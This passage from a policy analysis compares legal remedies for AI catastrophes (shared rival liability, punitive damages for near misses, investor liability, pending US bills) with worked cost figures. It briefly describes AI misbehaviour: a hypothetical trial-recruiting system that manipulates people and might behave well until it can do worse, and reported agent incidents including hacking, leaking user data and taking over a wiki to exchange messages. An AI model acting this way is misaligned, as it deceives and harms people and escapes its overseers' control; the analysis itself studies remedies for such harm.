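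The rule would make companies share liability for developing advanced models, whether or not they were partners of the lab that caused the disaster. Google would contribute to the damages from an Anthropic disaster because it develops Gemini, and it would owe the same if it had never bought a share in Anthropic. OpenAI would also have to pay, although it has no stake in Anthropic. A cloud company that developed no advanced models would owe nothing, however much it earned from Anthropic.

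Suppose the lab in the base case has four equally risky rivals. Each would owe $22.5 billion of the unpaid $90 billion. The safeguard still saves the lab $50 million, since the lab loses everything in a disaster either way, but it also saves each rival $112.5 million. The lab needs another $50 million to make the safeguard worth buying, so a single rival would gain by paying all of it. With eighteen rivals, each would save only $25 million. None would pay the $50 million alone, and each would have a reason to wait for the others.

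The rivals must also be able to pay. If all four rivals were as small as the lab, with $10 billion each, victims would get $50 billion from the five companies together, and a single accident would bankrupt the industry. Google and Meta could pay much more, so the rule would work best where rich companies and small labs compete. It would also make the rich companies the main guarantors of the small ones.

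Friedman's preferred trigger is an "exhaustion threshold", under which rivals pay nothing until the responsible lab has run out of money, so the lab can't rely on them to protect its own assets. If rivals had to pay for everything above $5 billion, the lab would have only $5 billion at stake, and the safeguard would save it $25 million instead of $50 million.

He nevertheless thinks exhaustion might be the wrong trigger for some AI firms. A bankrupt lab might have been close to an important safety discovery, or its staff and models might go to a less scrupulous buyer. Rivals could instead start paying when the liability exceeded a fixed sum or a set percentage of what the firm could afford, or when an official decided they should. To keep firms careful under an earlier trigger, the government could treat the rivals' payments as loans that the rescued firm had to repay.

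Friedman argues that if the rule did make firms more careless, their rivals would have more reason to watch them. But Lee, Mayers and Smith, in *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking* (1997), studied the insurance associations he uses as a model and found that insurers owned by shareholders held riskier assets after states introduced the associations, though insurers owned by their policyholders did not. The most likely explanation is that customers stopped worrying about whether their insurer was sound, and competitors didn't start monitoring in their place. AI firms have less supervision of this kind to lose, because strangers harmed by a worm were never watching the lab. Still, the study is a reason to doubt that rivals will monitor one another just because they share the liability.

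Firms might protect themselves by insuring one another. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* gives the example of large American law firms, which compete fiercely but jointly own insurers. Friedman suggests that a similar insurer for AI firms could give basic cover to those that meet minimum safety standards and sell more to those that do better.

### Damages for near misses

Weil wants courts to make AI labs pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Under his proposal, when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have become an uninsurable disaster, courts would award punitive damages on top of the victim's compensation, to punish the lab for the risk it took.

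In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial struggles to recruit honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer serious side effects and sue. A company could afford to compensate them, but their injuries show that the system deceives people in ways nobody intended. A more capable system with the same flaw might behave well until it had a chance to do something much worse.

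In the base case, the unpaid part of the disaster is $90 billion and its probability is 1%, so the lab imposes an expected loss of $900 million on strangers. Suppose near misses are ten times as common as disasters, which gives the lab a 10% chance of having one. If a court awarded $9 billion in punitive damages for each near miss, the lab would bear that $900 million itself. A safeguard that halved both risks would then save the lab $450 million in expected punitive damages, as well as the original $50 million. The total is again $500 million, but the lab, which makes the decision, now receives all of it.

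It would also change the cloud partner's view of a delay for more testing. A partner with 15% of the lab would lose $55 million in profit from the delay, but its share of the lab's saving would now be $75 million. It would therefore accept the delay, even without being liable itself.

All this depends on near misses being common. If they were only as likely as the disaster itself, the right award would be $90 billion, and the lab couldn't pay it. The safeguard would then save $100 million in total, just enough to break even. According to Weil, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but probably not with the most extreme risks if there are only ten. He suggests that the government might then have to approve models before release, as it does with drugs.

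There have been plenty of candidates in 2026. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes the attack on Hugging Face by 700 OpenAI agents and several other incidents that OpenAI later admitted. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki to exchange messages, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and broke into a private Australian government portal for Medicare. But nobody knows how many such incidents to expect for each catastrophe, because there hasn't been a catastrophe.

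To set punitive damages for a near miss, a court would have to estimate the harm from a disaster that didn't happen, which is much harder than adding up hospital bills. The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation or more. An award of $9 billion for a break-in that did $50 million of damage would be 180 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury can't punish a company directly for harming people who aren't part of the lawsuit. Congress might do better to create a civil penalty for dangerous near misses, payable to the government.

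Large penalties would give labs a strong reason to hide accidents or settle quietly. A lab might also prevent the small failures that people notice without fixing the flaw behind them. And if the disaster happened, its victims could recover no more money, since the lab would still have the same $10 billion, or less if it had already paid for a near miss.

### Swapping shares for loans

A cloud partner could avoid a rule on shareholder liability by lending to the lab instead of buying shares. About $6.2 billion of Amazon's investment in Anthropic is still in loans, so part of its money would already be outside the rule. A loan that converts into shares is the most convenient option, because the partner can convert it and take the profit if the lab does well, but is still only a lender if the lab causes a disaster before then.

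The remedy is to treat anything that rises in value with the lab, including convertible loans and options, as a share. An ordinary loan would not count, because the lender gets back only what it lent plus interest. If Amazon had made ordinary loans, its $13 billion investment would not have become a stake worth $220 billion. Few partners would give up gains of that size to avoid a small chance of liability.

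Long-term computing contracts are a more serious problem. A partner could sell all of its shares, keep the contract and still profit whenever the lab grew. It might then be keener on speed than before. In the delay example, a partner with no shares would lose $40 million of computing profit and gain nothing from the lower risk of a disaster. A badly drafted rule could remove the partner's only financial reason to care about that risk. Enterprise liability can deal with this if the test covers supply contracts as well as shares, but a wider test will also catch more ordinary suppliers.

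Weil acknowledges that labs might also move to countries with weaker liability rules. They would still be liable for injuring people elsewhere, but victims might find no assets to seize, so he suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's judgments. Making cloud partners liable would help too, because the largest cloud companies have property and customers in most rich countries and can't easily leave all of them.

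### Who would finance a new lab?

Defenders of the shield worry that cloud companies would stop investing in independent labs if they shared the labs' liability. A 1% chance of owing a full $100 billion would probably have stopped Google from paying $300 million for 10% of Anthropic in early 2023.

Proportionate liability would have deterred Google far less. Anthropic was worth about $3 billion, so it would have left about $97 billion of a $100 billion loss unpaid. Google's 10% share of that would have been $9.7 billion, and a 1% chance of owing it would have had an expected cost of $97 million. Google would probably have asked for a lower price but might well have invested. A 1% chance is also much too high for a lab of that size in 2023, whose models couldn't have done anything like $100 billion of damage.

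The rule is meant to cut off some funding. If a lab is worth financing only because strangers bear most of the risk, society is better off when investors refuse to fund it. But investors can't always tell which labs those are, and they may refuse careful ones too.

Shared residual liability would create a different barrier for new labs. A lab that reached the threshold for membership would become liable for the accidents of much larger companies. Its share under the formula would be small, but a small percentage of a trillion dollars could still ruin it. Capping each firm's payment according to its assets would protect new labs but would leave more of the damage unpaid.

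### Partners that want more control

A company that has to pay for a lab's mistakes will want a say in what the lab does, which is partly the aim of sharing liability. But OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately limited their investors' power, and liability would give cloud companies a good argument for taking that power back.

Full enterprise liability could also make a partner too cautious. Suppose a new model would earn the lab $2 billion and carry a 1% risk of a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the project is worth doing. A partner with 15% of the shares gets $285 million of the lab's expected profit, after allowing for the chance that the lab loses its $10 billion. But it also faces an expected bill of $900 million for the damage the lab can't pay for, so it would block the project if it could.

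The lab could offer to pay the partner for taking the risk, or the partner could buy the whole lab and keep all the profit. A purchase would suit the partner, but it would leave one fewer independent lab, and the buyer would be one of the companies that already dominate cloud computing.

Proportionate liability largely avoids this. The same partner would owe only 15% of the unpaid damages, or $135 million on average. It would still come out $150 million ahead, so it would approve the project. Because its share of the harm equals its share of the profit, it will support worthwhile projects and oppose the others, although computing fees still give it a slight bias towards growth. This is a good reason to prefer proportionate liability to full enterprise liability, even though charging one partner in proportion leaves much more of the damage unpaid.

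A law could also let partners insist on precautions without taking over the lab. It might let them inspect the lab's tests and require outside evaluators, while leaving product decisions to the lab's board. Congress took a similar approach for lenders in 1996.

### Rivals checking on rivals

Shared residual liability relies on competitors to supervise one another, which antitrust law normally discourages. If five labs agreed to postpone their next models, customers would wait longer for better products, and the labs might benefit from the reduced competition.

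Friedman thinks that genuine cooperation on safety would probably survive an antitrust challenge. American courts judge many agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. To remove any doubt, he would add an exemption to the law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a partial precedent. Roll Call notes that it lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Telling a rival about a dangerous flaw is very similar to this, but agreeing on when to release a model goes much further.

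Rivals may also press for measures that benefit them without improving safety. In an earlier example, a lab's delay shifted $300 million of profit to its competitors, who would welcome the delay even if it did nothing for safety. Labs also have good reason not to show their methods to competitors trying to copy them. An independent inspector funded by the whole industry could reduce both problems, as the nuclear operators' institute does, although members would still have to agree on what it should demand.

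### What Congress is considering

Several bills in Congress would make AI developers more liable, but none has become law. Based on how their sponsors and reporters describe them, none would make a company liable for owning part of a lab.

The most ambitious proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican put forward in the House in November 2026. It would include mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties for violations, according to Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The discussion draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Hugging Face could probably have relied on such a rule. The worm's victims might have a harder case, because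 the researchers asked for a worm, though not for its release.

The same draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials block dangerous models. These powers might do more than the draft's liability rule to prevent a disaster that no lab could pay for. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem.

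Representative Lori Trahan published a draft of the CLAIM Act in October. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, who would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That would help victims who couldn't prove negligence, but a poor lab still couldn't pay them in full. The bill could even weaken such a lab's incentive to buy the safeguard, which is worth twice as much to the lab under a negligence rule if a court would consider it when deciding whether the lab was negligent.

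Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have focused on hacking. Their bill would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). A cloud company that ran agents itself might be an operator, but one that only rented machines to a lab probably wouldn't be. Hawley is a Republican, but Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes him as at odds with much of his party and the White House over new AI rules.

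The Trump administration says it favours liability too, but under existing law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks prefer this approach to new regulation. However, the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent acts on its own. Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, without anyone being liable.

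The bill that comes closest to reaching a cloud partner is an older one, the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill that covers "deployers" as well as developers. The text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system, for themselves or for someone else. Amazon arguably does that when it runs Claude for its customers on Bedrock. A deployer can ask a court to dismiss it from a case if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Amazon might therefore lose that protection if Anthropic ran out of money. But the bill deals with defective products, so it would do little about a worm that escaped from the lab's own test.

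Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would also impose a duty of care on developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 RISE Act would instead give a conditional liability shield to developers that disclose how they trained their models, according to VentureBeat (2025).

Even advocates of strict liability tend to leave cloud companies out. The Future of Life Institute's model state law on catastrophes (2026) exempts distributors and infrastructure providers, and it voids contracts that make others cover a developer's liability. Amazon would be better off than under present law in one respect, because it couldn't be held liable under the new rule or be required to indemnify Anthropic for that liability. A separate product liability bill from the institute would let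 courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable. Amazon could be a distributor under that bill, but again for selling Claude, not for financing it.

### The remedies compared

The table uses the base case, in which the safeguard costs $100 million and saves society $500 million. The insurance policy is for $20 billion, and the asset requirement is $25 billion.

| Rule | Saving from the safeguard | Money for victims of the disaster | Information needed | Ease of evasion | Effect on competition |
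|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise liability | $500 million, of which $450 million is the partner's | $100 billion, if the partner can pay | Which companies form one business | Moderate; partners can restructure to fail the test | Partners may take control of labs or buy them |
| Proportionate liability for a 25% partner | $162.5 million | $32.5 billion | Who owned what, and when | Easy, unless the rule counts convertible loans | Young labs pay more for capital |
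| Proportionate liability for all shareholders | $500 million | Up to $100 billion, if victims can collect | The same, for every shareholder | Easy for small or foreign holders | Young labs pay more for capital |
| Shared residual liability | $50 million for the lab; up to $450 million more for rivals | Up to $100 billion, if rivals can pay | How risky each firm is | Hard for big developers; cloud companies without their own models escape | Heavy burden on new labs; some risk of collusion |
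| Punitive damages for near misses | Up to $500 million, if near misses are common | $10 billion at most | The size of a disaster that didn't happen | Labs can hide near misses | Little direct effect |
| Compulsory insurance | About $150 million if the insurer can observe care, otherwise about $50 million | $30 billion | How careful the lab is | Hard, unless the lab can use its own captive insurer | Premiums weigh most on start-ups |
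| Minimum assets | $125 million, if the lab can raise the money | $25 billion | What the lab owns and owes | Moderate; labs can overvalue their assets | Shuts out poorer labs |
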